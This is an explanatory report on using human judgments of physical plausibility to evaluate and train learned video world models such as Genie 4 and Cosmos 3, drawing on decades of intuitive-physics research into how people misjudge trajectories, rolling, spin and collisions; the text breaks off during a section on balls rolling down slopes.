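# When human judgments of physical plausibility can supervise learned world models

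## Learned world models and the use of human plausibility ratings

A learned world model is an AI model that learns from data, mostly recorded video, to predict how a scene will change over time. Given a picture of a glass at the edge of a table, it generates the next few seconds, usually as video, in which the glass stays still, tips or falls. The definition in Google's *Project Genie* also includes predicting how actions affect the scene, which an ordinary video generator does not have to do. *Introducing GWM-1* (2025), an announcement from the video-generation company Runway, describes a world model as a system that forms its own internal picture of an environment, then works out from that picture what will happen next.

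In a conventional physics simulator, an engineer sets the strength of gravity and the friction of each surface. A learned world model has no such settings. Whatever it gets right about falling, sliding and colliding comes from regularities in its training clips. Developers therefore have to check the physics in the model's output, commonly by showing clips to people and asking whether the motion looks right. A plausibility rating is a person's judgment of whether a clip looks physically possible, or which of two clips looks more so.

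### What the models are for

Google opened its newest world model, Genie 4, to paying subscribers on 18 November 2026 (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). It generates a scene from a text description or an image, and the user can move through the scene and change it with further instructions while it runs. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, lists possible uses that include film-making, interactive learning, spatial design and creating worlds where AI agents can learn new skills. In an early robotics trial, a language model writes a plan for a task and feeds each step as a caption to Genie 4, which renders the scene as the plan unfolds. Genie 4 currently supports about a minute of continuous interaction, and objects can drift or change during a session.

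The chip maker NVIDIA designs its Cosmos models for robots and vehicles. *Cosmos 3* (2026) explains that training a robot in the real world is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so developers want to do it in simulation. Cosmos 3 is a single model that handles language, images, video, audio and robot actions. It can generate artificial training footage, and developers can train it further to work as a policy, the program that turns a robot's camera images into its next movement. NVIDIA built one such policy for a robot arm. It uses three camera views to predict the arm's next 32 joint positions, about two seconds of movement. During training, it also had to predict the matching video frames.

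World models can also be used for planning. A home robot clearing a dinner table could simulate several movements, compare the predicted results and carry out the one predicted to leave the plates intact.

A policy can also practise inside the model. Joshi (2026), in *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation*, announced versions of Cosmos 3 for interactive simulation on 5 November 2026. PyTorchKR's *NVIDIA, 행동과 제어 입력에 반응해 다음 장면을 생성하는 Cosmos 3 월드 시뮬레이션* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, describes a loop in which the policy sends an action, the model generates the next short piece of video, and the policy takes that video as its new camera view. According to the summary, NVIDIA wrote in its technical report that whether the models are fit for training or testing policies still needs separate verification.

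*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) describes a system that also uses the video model to score the policy. A small added network takes the video model's internal state as input and predicts a reward, a number for how well the attempt went. By design, the reward follows what the generated video shows, so a wrong prediction of motion can affect the policy through both the images and the reward.

### Plausibility and physical accuracy

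Two facts of physics are enough to follow most of the evidence. An object with no net force on it moves in a straight line at constant speed. A thrown ball, if air resistance is small, keeps its horizontal speed and gains downward speed at a constant rate *g*, about 9.8 m/s². For a ball thrown horizontally at speed *v*, the horizontal distance after time *t* is *x* = *vt* and the drop is *y* = ½*gt*². Substituting *t* = *x*/*v* gives *y* = *gx*²/(2*v*²), a parabola.

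A thrown ball follows a parabola for any value of *g*, so a viewer who looks only at the shape of its path will find nothing wrong with it. The drop depends on *g* multiplied by the square of the time, so a ball falling under half the Earth's gravity moves exactly like a ball in correct footage played at 71% speed. To notice the error, the viewer needs some sense of how large the scene is and how quickly things of that size fall.

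A clip can be plausible (it looks possible to people) without being physically accurate (its motion agrees with measurement or a trustworthy simulation). *WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave video models the start of a physics clip and measured how they continued it. The generated objects usually dropped straight down or followed a parabola, as they should, but they did not accelerate at 9.8 m/s². When Cosmos 2.5, a predecessor of Cosmos 3, continued real footage, dropped objects accelerated at about 4.8 m/s² on average, with wide variation between clips.

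Whether a clip is physically plausible is also a separate question from whether it is real footage. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a large study of faults in generated video, points out that a generated clip can be physically realistic, and that real footage can look impossible when played in reverse, as when water refreezes into ice. Viewers can also recognise a fake from waxy skin or a flickering background without judging its physics.

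In a film, the gap between plausible and accurate physics hardly matters, because an error that no viewer notices does no harm. But a robot acts on real objects, which fall at 9.8 m/s² whatever the training clips showed. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that a simulator with the wrong gravity cannot supply training data for a model that must work in the real world.

An object takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre under normal gravity, but 0.65 seconds at 4.8 m/s². A robot that learned to catch from clips showing the slower fall would close its gripper a fifth of a second late, after the object had gone past. Adding real recordings to the training data would probably reduce that error, though it is hard to predict by how much.

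### How people's judgments enter

Researchers collect plausibility ratings in several formats, and the format limits what they can learn. Zhang and colleagues showed 16 untrained viewers a shuffled mix of clips, half real and half generated, and asked them to answer yes or no to whether each looked physically realistic. They told viewers to answer "realistic" unless they saw a clear fault. The study gathered more than 12,000 answers, but a "no" does not show what the viewer objected to.

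Upadhyay and colleagues had 50 people each score 60 clips from 1 to 10 on realism, quality of motion, consistency and overall quality. They used the scores to check an automatic measure, the overlap between where objects appeared in the generated clip and where they should have been. If the scores and the overlap rise together, developers can use the overlap instead of human raters. Scales register finer differences than yes/no answers do, but two people may give different scores to clips they judge equally good.

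Pairwise choice avoids that problem because the viewer only has to pick the better of two clips. But the chosen clip can still be physically wrong, as when gravity is at half its normal strength in one clip and a third in the other.

Written descriptions of faults carry the most information but take the most labour to collect. Zhang and colleagues recruited 90 annotators with science or engineering degrees and trained them over six sessions to write these descriptions. Two annotators independently examined each clip using slow-motion playback, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. The final record includes the time of each fault to a tenth of a second, its category (such as a vanishing object or an effect without a cause) and a written explanation. In one clip, a piece of ice grew as it melted. The annotators found at least one fault in 83.3% of generated third-person clips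 and 93.5% of generated first-person clips.

For Cosmos 3, NVIDIA breaks the judgment into yes/no questions, each about a single fact. One group covers physical laws, and the others cover the clip's match to the prompt, geometry and visual integrity. An AI model drafts the questions and human experts refine them. NVIDIA aims to replace subjective grading with checking facts, which should make two raters' answers easier to compare. The method still depends on asking the right questions. The answer to "Does the ball fall after the hand releases it?" is yes at almost any value of *g*, so that question would rarely reveal that a model has the strength of gravity wrong.

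The most direct use of these answers is to test a model, either to compare two versions or to decide whether one is ready for release. Developers can also use ratings for training. They collect ratings on a sample of clips and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the scores people would give. They then adjust the generator so that its clips earn higher scores from the reward model, which can grade far more clips than people could watch. Some methods skip the reward model and train the generator directly on people's choices.

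*World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes training Cosmos 2.5, a model meant for robots, against VideoAlign, a reward model that scores how well a clip matches its prompt, the quality of its motion and its visual quality. The developers then asked people to vote between clips made before and after this training, and on average people preferred the clips made after it. The votes are good evidence that the clips became more pleasing but weak evidence that their physics improved, because a sharper picture or a closer match to the prompt could also win the vote.

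### Detected, missed and preferred errors, and hidden properties

A motion error can lower a clip's plausibility rating, leave it unchanged or raise it. Ratings cannot provide any information about some quantities, because the clip does not determine them.

| Term | What happens to the rating | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detected error | People rate the clip lower than a correct one | A ball passes through a closed door |
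| Missed error | People rate the clip the same as a correct one | A ball bounces slightly too high and nobody marks it down |
| Preferred error | People rate the clip higher than a correct one | A pendulum swings too slowly and viewers find it more natural than a real one |
| Hidden property | No viewer could judge the quantity from the clip alone | A crate slides to a stop on a floor whose roughness the picture does not show |

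These categories depend on the viewers as well as the clip. An error that a casual viewer misses may be obvious to an engineer with slow-motion playback. They also require a comparison with a correct clip, since a low score alone might reflect an ugly picture or a harsh rater.

The distinction between detected, missed and preferred errors matters most when ratings are used to train the generator. Training can remove an error that raters detect, because clips without it score higher. It can't correct an error that raters miss, because clips with and without it score the same. If raters prefer an error to correct physics, training moves the generator toward the error, and collecting more ratings of the same kind reinforces it.

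Missed errors and hidden properties can look alike in the data, since in both cases people give the right and the wrong clip the same score. The evidence of a missed error is on the screen, so a better question or a measuring tool might reveal it. Neither would reveal a hidden property, because nothing on the screen shows it. The crate could stop after one metre or after two, and both clips would be possible. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own study, where annotators could infer force and energy only indirectly from what they saw. Wrong gravity can be either kind of problem. A viewer can notice it if a person or a door gives the scene a known size, but may not be able to if a plain ball falls against a blank wall.

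### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

To find out whether people detect an error, a researcher needs both the hit rate, which is the share of faulty clips that viewers call faulty, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct clips that they call faulty.

Suppose a test contains 100 faulty clips and 100 correct ones. One viewer flags 60 of the faulty clips and 20 of the correct ones, for a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Another viewer flags all 200 clips. Their hit rate is 100%, but they have detected nothing, because they would have given the same answers if no clip had been faulty. Their false-alarm rate, also 100%, shows this. A viewer who approves every clip also detects nothing, and both of their rates are zero.

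Zhang and colleagues combine the two numbers in a statistic called Youden's *J*, which is the share of real clips that viewers call realistic minus the share of generated clips that they call realistic. The first share equals one minus the false-alarm rate and the second equals one minus the hit rate, so *J* is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The first viewer above scores 40 percentage points. The viewer who calls everything fake scores zero, as does the one who calls everything realistic.

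Instructions affect both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Raters told to object only to clear faults will raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors than raters told to report anything odd. A hit rate is therefore hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate, and hit rates from studies with different instructions are hard to compare. The baseline is simpler when raters choose between a correct clip and a faulty one, because guessing picks the correct clip half the time.

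The choice of clips affects what a hit rate means as much as the calculation does. Zhang and colleagues generated videos from 1,500 real source clips and kept the 1,121 sources whose generated versions showed clear physical faults. Without that screening, a viewer who rightly approved a flawless generated clip would have been counted as missing an error. But the screening was also a visual check, so clips whose only faults were too subtle to see at that stage were unlikely to be included. A high hit rate on this set therefore shows that viewers can spot visible faults, but gives almost no information about how well they judge clips that look right but are physically wrong.

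## What people predict from drawings

The oldest evidence on how people expect objects to move comes from pencil-and-paper tests. A researcher shows someone a still diagram, for example of a ball about to leave a tube, and the person draws the path they expect it to take. These tests measure what people believe about motion when they have to work out an answer, and many people make the same mistakes.

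### Tubes, pendulums and dropped objects

Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green, psychologists at Johns Hopkins University, published the best-known of these studies in *Science* in 1980. They gave 47 students diagrams of balls on curved paths and asked how each ball would move once nothing forced it to curve. The right answer is always a straight line. According to *Naive physics*, a December 1980 report in The Christian Science Monitor, 33% of the students drew a curved path for a ball leaving a C-shaped tube, 51% drew one for a spiral tube, and 30% expected a ball whirled on a string to keep curving after its release. Most of the students had taken physics: 22 had completed a high school course and 10 had completed at least one in college.

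Suppose the tube lies flat on a table and curves with a radius *r* of 0.5 m, and the ball rolls through it at a speed *v* of 2 m/s. An object moving in a circle accelerates toward the centre at *v*²/*r*, which here is 8 m/s², about four-fifths of the acceleration of a falling object. Inside the tube, the outer wall supplies that acceleration by pushing the ball inward. Past the opening, nothing pushes the ball sideways, so it travels in a straight line. A quarter of a second after leaving the tube, a ball that kept following the circle would be 23 cm to the side of that line.

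Some of the students told interviewers that the tube gives the ball a curving "momentum", which then wears off. Psychologists call this an impetus belief, the mistaken idea that a moving object carries an internal force that keeps it on its former path and then fades. The name comes from medieval physics, where scholars such as Jean Buridan used impetus to explain why a thrown stone keeps moving after it leaves the hand.

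*Understanding Projectile Acceleration* (Hecht and Bertamini, 2000) reproduces a drawing of a cannonball's path that Paulus Puchner made in 1577 to teach the gunners of the Saxon artillery. The ball climbs in a straight line, follows a circular arc and then drops vertically. Galileo did not propose the parabola until the early seventeenth century. Puchner's gunners could still hit their targets because they first fired a test shot at 45° to find the cannon's maximum range, then used that range to set other angles. The vertical drop in the drawing probably came from observation, since real cannonballs tended to come down almost vertically.

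Caramazza, McCloskey and Green used a pendulum in a second study, published in 1981. They asked where the weight would go if someone cut the string at different points in the swing. At the lowest point, the weight is moving horizontally, so it would fall along a parabola. At the end of the swing, it is momentarily still, so it would fall straight down. About a third of the participants predicted a parabola there too, as if the weight were still moving sideways.

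People make the opposite mistake when a moving person or vehicle drops an object. In McCloskey's research, 36% of participants predicted that a ball dropped from a flying aeroplane would fall straight down. The ball actually keeps the plane's forward speed and falls along a parabola. McCloskey, Allyson Washburn and Linda Felch examined this straight-down belief in 1983. If a person walking at 1.5 m/s drops a ball from a height of 1.2 m, it lands half a second later next to the walker, because both have moved about 74 cm forward. Someone with the straight-down belief would draw it landing directly below the point of release.

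In laboratory problems of this kind, 30% to 50% of participants typically give an impetus answer. Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986) showed in *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems* that the rate depends heavily on how the researcher describes the problem. They fixed a clear plastic spiral tube to a board on a table and asked 80 students to draw the path of a ball bearing leaving the tube, and the path of water leaving the same tube when fed by a hose. 31 students drew a straight path for the ball, and 53 drew one for the water.

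Solving the water problem first did not reliably help students with the ball problem. Among students who answered the water problem correctly, 58% were right about the ball if they had done the water problem first, compared with 37% if they had done the ball problem first. With groups of about 26, that difference could easily be chance. In a second experiment, Kaiser and colleagues added a rifle with a curved barrel and asked some participants why their answers differed. One of them, who had earned top grades in two years of high school physics, said that bullets always go straight and that water seems to come straight out of a twisted garden hose, but that the ball would follow the tube round. Others thought that water, unlike a solid ball, could not pick up a curving momentum.

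### Where a thrown ball moves fastest

While tube and pendulum drawings test what people predict about the shape of a path, Hecht and Bertamini asked about speed. They showed 176 American undergraduates a drawing of one stick figure throwing a ball to another. Some students saw the ball's path drawn as an arc, and others saw it as a straight line. Each student put a cross where they thought the ball would be moving fastest, then chose a description of how its speed changed during the flight.

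Without air resistance, a ball thrown at 20 m/s and 30° above the horizontal has a horizontal speed of 17.3 m/s and an initial upward speed of 10 m/s. At the top of its flight the upward speed is zero, so the ball is at its slowest, 17.3 m/s. It is moving at 20 m/s again when it falls back to the height of the hand. Air resistance makes the catch slower than the throw, so the ball is fastest at release. On average, the students put the fastest point near the middle of the path. Those who saw the arc put it especially close to the top, where the ball is slowest.

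The averages may combine different beliefs, because in a later version the crosses formed three clusters, near the thrower, in the middle and near the catcher. The multiple-choice answers are easier to interpret. In the first experiment, 47.2% of students chose one of the two descriptions in which the ball speeds up after leaving the hand.

Hecht and Bertamini repeated the test with 48 students at a British university, most of them on a sports studies course, and 39.6% chose one of those descriptions. They then gave it to another 84 students with the multiple-choice question first, in case marking the drawing had pushed people into an answer they then had to defend. The share choosing one of those descriptions rose to 60.7%.

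| Answer chosen | Experiment 1 (176 people) | Experiment 3A (48 people) | Experiment 3B, question first (84 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 9.1% | 14.6% | 15.5% |
| Speeds up throughout | 10.2% | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| Slows down throughout | 23.3% | 35.4% | 15.5% |
| Speeds up, then slows down | 36.9% | 35.4% | 53.6% |
| Slows down, then speeds up | 17.6% | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Other | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |

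For a ball on an arc, the right answer is that it slows down and then speeds up. For a fast throw that is nearly straight, constant speed or steady slowing is acceptable. Any students who considered only the ball's horizontal speed would also have chosen one of those two answers. "Speeds up, then slows down" is wrong under every reading of the question, but it was the most common answer in the first and third groups and tied for most common in the second.

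Between these tests, Hecht and Bertamini asked 96 students to rate twelve drawn paths from 1 (impossible) to 10 (very natural). The paths included a parabola, a circular arc, a sine curve, a hyperbola, Puchner's cannonball path, a straight line and a "bent line" that went straight up to a corner and straight down again. Five of the shapes also appeared in lopsided versions, with the first half stretched to 150% of its width and the second half squeezed to 50%.

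Students rated the sine curve as highly as the parabola, and slightly higher in one comparison. The mistake is understandable because, at the same width and height, the two curves never differ by more than about 6% of the height. Students rated the circular arc a little lower. They rated Puchner's path about as highly as the hyperbola and higher than the bent line, which suggests that people objected more to sharp corners than to the wrong curve.

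The lopsided paths are stronger evidence of tolerance. Stretching and squeezing puts the highest point three-quarters of the way to the catcher, yet on average it had no significant effect on the ratings. Air resistance makes real paths lopsided, so the students had some reason to accept the lopsided drawings. But the effect is modest in an ordinary throw. A baseball thrown at 60 mph and 20° above the horizontal still covers about 90% of the distance it would cover in a vacuum.

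### A theory or a rule of thumb

In *Naive Theories of Motion*, McCloskey (1983) argued that people develop a theory of motion from everyday experience and that it resembles the medieval impetus theory, in which setting an object in motion gives it an internal force that gradually runs out. His main evidence came from long interviews with 13 people who thought aloud as they solved problems, and he concluded that 11 of them held such a theory. The theory can also accommodate the belief that a carried object falls straight down when dropped, if people think that a carried object, unlike a thrown one, receives no impetus of its own.

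Children's drawings fit the idea that people acquire the belief that a ball leaving a curved tube keeps curving. In *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986) gave the curved-tube problem to children aged 4 to 12 and to college students. The youngest children did as well as the college students, while school-age children were more likely than either group to draw a curved path. If the error came only from a lack of experience, the youngest children should have done worst.

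People who hold a theory of motion should give the same answer whenever the same principle applies. Cooke and Breedin (1994), in *Constructing naive theories of motion on the fly*, tested this on 60 people with four problems: a tube, a ball rolling off a cliff, a cut pendulum and a rocket that fires its engine while drifting sideways. Each problem had three slightly different versions, and participants explained every answer in writing. To count as holding a mistaken theory, a person had to make the same kind of error in explaining all three versions of at least two problems. Three people met that standard, all with impetus explanations. In a second experiment with 148 people, nobody met it with impetus explanations, although 30 people gave correct Newtonian explanations just as consistently.

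Cooke and Breedin also found that about half of the impetus explanations accompanied a correct prediction of the path. They concluded that people build both the answer and the explanation on the spot, from what they remember and what stands out in the diagram. For example, one participant thought a ball would follow the curve of a cliff because the cliff was curved.

Ranney (1994), in *Relative consistency and subjects' "theories" in domains such as naive physics*, objected that the test was too crude to detect a theory even if people had one. It counted different ideas as a single impetus theory, such as the idea that a ball keeps curving after it leaves a tube and the idea that a ball loses its earlier motion and falls straight down from a cliff. The "correct" drawings for two versions of the cliff problem were also wrong, because they showed the ball falling vertically before it reached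 the ground.

Ranney also disputed the claim that impetus explanations were unrelated to wrong answers. In the second experiment, people drew or chose the wrong path 24% of the time overall but 44% of the time when they gave an impetus explanation. People may also leave out of a brief written answer a belief that an interviewer would uncover. Nearly half of the explanations in the first experiment omitted something essential or just restated the problem, so the count of three people in 60 is probably too low.

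But Ranney agreed that people's answers change with the setting, and he did not defend a single theory. He doubted the consistency that Caramazza and colleagues seemed to have found in 1981, partly because the analysis had left out answers that did not fit.

Maria Kozhevnikov and Mary Hegarty proposed in 2001 that impetus is a heuristic people use when they lack the information or time to do better. In *How persistent are intuitive (erroneous) beliefs?*, Helen De Cruz describes how they showed expert physicists a moving object that froze and then vanished, and asked them to recall where it had been. The physicists typically remembered it as further along than it was, in a direction that matched impetus better than Newton's laws. They knew the correct theory, so it is hard to attribute the error to a mistaken theory. A heuristic would also explain why people's predictions differ for the water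 and the ball. People who can remember water leaving a garden hose wouldn't need the heuristic, but few have seen a ball leave a spiral tube, so they would have to rely on it.

Neither account easily explains Hecht and Bertamini's results. An impetus belief predicts that a thrown ball will slow down, because it has the most impetus as it leaves the hand and loses it from then on. To speed up, the ball would have to gain impetus after release. Hecht and Bertamini concluded that neither impetus theory nor Aristotle's physics could explain their students' answers, and suggested that people were projecting the acceleration of the throwing arm onto the ball. A supporter of the heuristic can reply that people have several rules of thumb and apply impetus only to some problems. That may well be true, but the heuristic is then hard to test unless someone can say in advance which problems it covers.

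On balance, the evidence favours a collection of shortcuts over a single theory. If people use different shortcuts for a ball, a hose and a rocket, a developer has to measure the errors in their plausibility ratings separately for each kind of scene, because there is no shared mistaken theory from which to work out corrections for every scene.

### Choosing a path instead of drawing one

A person who rates a video judges a path the model has already produced, rather than having to come up with one. Cooke and Breedin compared these two tasks by asking some participants to draw the path and others to pick it from a set of drawings. In their second experiment, participants without much physics drew the right path 58% of the time but picked it from a pair 75% of the time. On the standard rocket problem, the figures were 25% and 72%. Guessing would give 50% in the picking task, so participants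 showed some ability to recognise the rocket's path but not mastery of the problem.

Smith, Battaglia and Vul argue more broadly in *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* that people have several systems of physical knowledge, some more accurate than others, and select one according to the task. If they are right, someone could draw a curved path for the ball leaving the tube and still find the same path absurd in a video. The drawing would be good evidence of how that person reasons about the problem, but it wouldn't reliably predict how they would rate the video.

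Drawings leave out timing, so they cannot show whether a viewer would notice the weak gravity that Upadhyay and colleagues measured in generated video. Asking where a thrown ball moves fastest tests people's beliefs about speed, but a student can believe that the ball speeds up after release without being able to see whether it does.

The curved-tube problem has been the main test of whether people accept the paths they draw when they see those paths on screen. *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories* (Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson, 1985) found that adults chose the correct path more often when they saw the possible paths in motion than when they saw still pictures.

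## What looks natural in simple animations

Many people who predict on paper that a ball will keep curving after it leaves a curved tube think that path looks wrong when it is animated. *Observer Properties for Understanding Dynamical Displays* (Proffitt and Kaiser, 1991) described this as the general result of experiments that presented the classic problems in both forms. Participants made the usual mistakes on paper, but when they watched computer animations, they called the mistaken paths unnatural and chose the correct ones.

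In their 1985 experiments, Kaiser and colleagues found that some women still chose a curved path for the tube even when they saw it in motion, while no man preferred the kind of curve that an impetus belief would produce. With still pictures, the curved path was the women's most common choice. Differences in physics teaching did not explain the gap between men and women. Fifth-grade children chose much as the men did, although school-age children often draw the curved path. Telling adults to imagine the ball moving did not improve their answers to the still pictures, so they seem to have needed to see the motion.

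The cut pendulum suggests why motion helps. Proffitt and Kaiser pointed out that anyone can say what a stationary object does when someone lets go of it. If the string breaks at the end of a swing, the weight is stationary at that instant, and the hard part on paper is realising this. In an animation, the viewer sees the swing stop before the fall begins and can deal with the two motions separately.

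In a replication for UC San Diego's *Animation Project*, participants ranked five possible outcomes of cutting the string by how natural they seemed. They tended to answer wrongly from a diagram and correctly from the animations, regardless of which they saw first. Even people who had just answered correctly from the animations tended to get the same question wrong as a diagram. A written physics test would therefore be a poor way to choose raters for scenes like this one.

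Watching also helps with a puzzle about floating. A toy boat carrying a steel bolt floats in a fish tank, and someone moves the bolt from the boat into the water. Steel is about eight times as dense as water, so an 80 g bolt displaces 80 cm³ of water while the boat carries it, but only its own volume, about 10 cm³, once it sinks. The water level therefore falls. Most of the university students Proffitt and Kaiser describe said it would stay the same.

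The researchers then built a real tank in which the experimenter could raise or lower the water as the bolt went in, and asked people to say when the experimenter had done this. The natural result looked right to them, but the result that people usually predict looked contrived, and they laughed when the water rushed back up around one small bolt.

The belief that a carried object falls straight down when dropped also seems to weaken when people watch the fall in an animation. *Infants Sensitivity to Effects of Gravity on Visible Object Motion* cites work in which an object dropped from a moving carrier looked natural to adults only if it fell along a parabola.

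### One quantity at a time

In *Understanding natural dynamics*, Proffitt and Gilden (1989) proposed that people can use only one kind of information about an event at a time, so they judge events well when a single quantity determines the answer and badly when they have to combine several.

In the simplest events, only the position of an object's centre of mass matters, so a physicist could treat the object as a point. In other events, the object's shape, orientation or rotation also affects what happens. Proffitt and Kaiser used a toy top to explain the difference. A dropped top falls the same way whether or not it is spinning. But when the top is balanced on a stand, spinning makes it lean and slowly circle instead of falling over. Because the same object can appear in both kinds of event, a developer can't sort clips into easy and hard ones just by listing the objects in them.

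Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues (1992), in *Influence of animation on dynamical judgments*, concluded that animation produces accurate judgments when only one dimension of information matters. The advantage disappeared in more complicated events and when the researchers removed or degraded the motion information. Raters who see a few still frames or a stuttering clip may therefore lose much of the benefit of animation.

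Wheels are a good example of a complicated event. An object that rolls down a slope without slipping accelerates at

*a* = *g* sin *θ* / (1 + *k*),

where *θ* is the angle of the slope and *k* describes how far the object's mass lies from its centre. For a thin rim *k* is 1, for a solid disc it is ½, and for a solid ball it is ⅖. The total mass and the radius make no difference. A rim therefore accelerates at half of *g* sin *θ* and a disc at two-thirds of it, and the rim takes about 15% longer to reach the bottom.

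In the wheel experiments that Proffitt and Kaiser describe, participants saw pairs of wheels and predicted which would get down a ramp first. They were unsure whether mass and radius mattered, but generally agreed that it didn't matter whether the wheel was a rim or a disc. In *Understanding wheel dynamics*, Proffitt, Kaiser and Whelan (1990) found that undergraduates made large errors about wheels both when they watched the motion and when they solved problems. Bicycle racers and high school physics teachers had similar misunderstandings.

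The 20 teachers could work out the right answers with time and writing materials, but their immediate impressions were no better than the students'. Proffitt and Kaiser also informally asked university physics professors the same questions, and they did about as badly when they had to answer quickly without writing anything down. So paying physicists for snap ratings of generated video would probably not help much with rolling and spinning objects.

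The clearest animated test used a satellite made of solar panels spinning in space. When the panels open, mass moves outward and the spin slows, as a skater slows by stretching out their arms. The spin rate multiplied by the moment of inertia (a measure of how much mass lies far from the axis) stays constant, so doubling the moment of inertia halves the spin rate. Participants watched the panels open and judged whether the new spin rate was natural or needed some unseen force.

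When a spinning satellite opened its panels, viewers objected only if it stopped or reversed direction. They found it equally natural for the satellite to slow by the right amount, slow by the wrong amount, keep spinning at the same rate or speed up. The results were equivalent when the panels closed. In terms of plausibility ratings, viewers detected the error when the spin reversed but missed it when the spin rate changed in the wrong direction.

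Viewers could presumably see that the satellite had sped up, but did not know that it shouldn't have. Proffitt and Kaiser cite an earlier experiment in which people could tell two rotation speeds apart almost as well as two straight-line speeds, so poor perception of rotation does not explain the mistake.

Collisions have the same difficulty. Suppose a 1 kg ball moving at 3 m/s hits a stationary 2 kg ball head-on, and the collision loses no energy. The lighter ball bounces back at 1 m/s and the heavier one moves off at 2 m/s. These speeds determine the ratio of the masses, so a viewer could in principle work out the relative mass from the clip.

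To judge which ball is lighter, people use one of two shortcuts. They pick either the ball that bounces back or the ball that moves faster after the collision. For these two balls, only the first shortcut gives the right answer. When the shortcuts disagreed in the experiments, people's answers fell to chance instead of averaging the two. Raters could therefore miss a video model's inconsistent masses in collisions where both speed and direction matter.

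The one-quantity rule is useful for guessing where ratings will fail, but it is hard to refute. Proffitt and Gilden allow that people also misjudge a simple event if they mistake it for a complicated one, so a defender of the rule can explain any failure on a simple event this way. Thrown and falling objects are the main test, because only the position of their centre of mass should matter, yet viewers sometimes accept or even prefer the wrong motion.

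### Thrown balls

Hecht and Bertamini had found that many students believe a thrown ball speeds up after it leaves the hand. In their fourth experiment, they tested whether people also see such a throw as natural. Eleven students in Munich watched one stick figure throw a ball to another over a simulated distance of 23.4 m. They could replay each throw before rating it from 0 (unnatural) to 12 (natural).

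The ball always followed a parabola or, with simulated air resistance, a slightly compressed one. Only its horizontal speed, which should stay almost constant, was unusual. In one version it started at 8.1 m/s, then sped up to 14.6 m/s a fifth of the way along. In others it slowed early, changed speed just before the catch, or moved unusually fast or slowly in the middle.

For throws at 10° above the horizontal, the students rated a ball that sped up soon after release as more natural than one with constant horizontal speed. At 45°, they preferred constant speed. They also gave high ratings at 45° to a ball that slowed down early, which suggests they expected gravity to slow a steep throw but did not separate its vertical speed from its horizontal speed. Across the two angles, a ball that slowed just before reaching the catcher looked somewhat more natural than one that did not.

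Early acceleration in a shallow throw therefore counts as a preferred error, but the comparison has a flaw. To keep the path the same size on the screen at different speeds, Hecht and Bertamini changed the strength of gravity. In the 10° throws it ranged from 1.4 to 5.6 m/s², so all of these throws were physically wrong, including those with constant horizontal speed. They justified this with earlier evidence that people are insensitive to changes in gravity. Still, the students gave the 10° throws an average of only 3.98 out of 12, so the accelerating ball may have looked unnatural too, but less so than the others.

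Hecht and Bertamini used a more realistic scene in their fifth experiment. Nine students in Bielefeld watched a three-dimensional figure with jointed arms throw a ball into a vat. Gravity was always 9.8 m/s², the launch angle was 22.5°, and some throws went away from the viewer. To create an error, the researchers multiplied the ball's horizontal speed by 1.1 or 1.3 on each of six frames (about a quarter of a second in total), or slowed it by a matching amount, either just after release or just before landing.

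This time the correct throw got the highest average rating. Throws with early acceleration came second, then those with early slowing, and those with errors near the landing came last. Viewers rated throws with large errors lower than throws with small ones. They also distinguished correct throws from incorrect ones more clearly when the ball crossed the screen than when it travelled into the distance.

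The nine viewers disagreed somewhat, which the averages don't show. Two gave their highest ratings to the ball that sped up after release. Another two rated the correct throw highest and everything else equally low. The other five also rated the correct throw highest, but found early acceleration more natural than early slowing.

The second experiment had a more realistic scene, correct gravity, a steeper throw and no catcher, so it is hard to tell which change altered the results. The missing catcher may explain why slowing at the end no longer looked natural. Hecht and Bertamini thought the weaker preference for acceleration was most likely due to the launch angle, since a shallow throw at 10° needs unusual force to reach its target.

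Both samples are too small to show how common the preference is. Each person rated many throws, which makes the averages more reliable for those people but not for anyone else. If two people in nine prefer the accelerating ball, the 95% confidence interval for the share in the wider population runs from about 3% to 60%. A majority vote between two clips would nearly always favour the correct throw at the low end of that range, but could favour the error at the high end.

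In the fourth experiment, students had to mark the part of each throw's path that looked strange before rating the throw. They found the rating easy, but many were uncomfortable with the marking, and the experimenter had to tell them not to worry about it. Their marks showed no obvious pattern, so Hecht and Bertamini did not analyse them further. A rater who gives a clip a low score may therefore be unable to say when the error happened, even if the score is right.

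### Sliding and rolling down slopes

Objects descend more slowly on a slope than in free fall, which gives people longer to judge the motion. Galileo used slopes for the same reason. *Rolling Motion Along an Incline* (Ceccarelli, La Scaleia and colleagues, 2018) reviews several earlier studies in which viewers judged this kind of motion badly.

In the late 1950s, the psychologist Paolo Bozzi showed people a square sliding down a line and asked which of several motions looked most like sliding without friction. A frictionless square would speed up steadily all the way down, but viewers preferred one that sped up at first and then kept a constant speed. Vicovaro, Noventa and Battaglini (2019), in *Intuitive physics of gravitational motion*, add that the preferred square stopped accelerating after a third of the distance. A correctly sliding square has only 58% of its final speed by then, so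 viewers were rejecting a large further increase in speed.

Heiko Hecht later tested animated wheels rolling downhill. Viewers found very different patterns of acceleration equally natural and mostly ignored how the wheel turned. Human raters might therefore not penalize a video model for making a wheel spin at the wrong rate for its forward speed.

In an experiment Rohrer published in 2003, participants rated animations of a marble rolling down curved slopes. In some, the marble obeyed Newton's laws. In others, it moved according to a common mistaken belief and violated the constraints that gravity imposes. Participants rated the incorrect motion as more natural.

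Ceccarelli and colleagues suspected that these failures came from the displays, which showed abstract shapes with little sense of scale. People are good at catching a real ball rolling down a slope, so they must have some usable information about its acceleration. To give viewers similar information in a judgment task, the researchers built a full-scale virtual version of their laboratory. Viewers wore stereo glasses, and the scene adjusted as they moved their heads. They saw a textured ball 13.5 cm across roll down a plane 1.8 m long, with furniture and three human figures nearby for scale.

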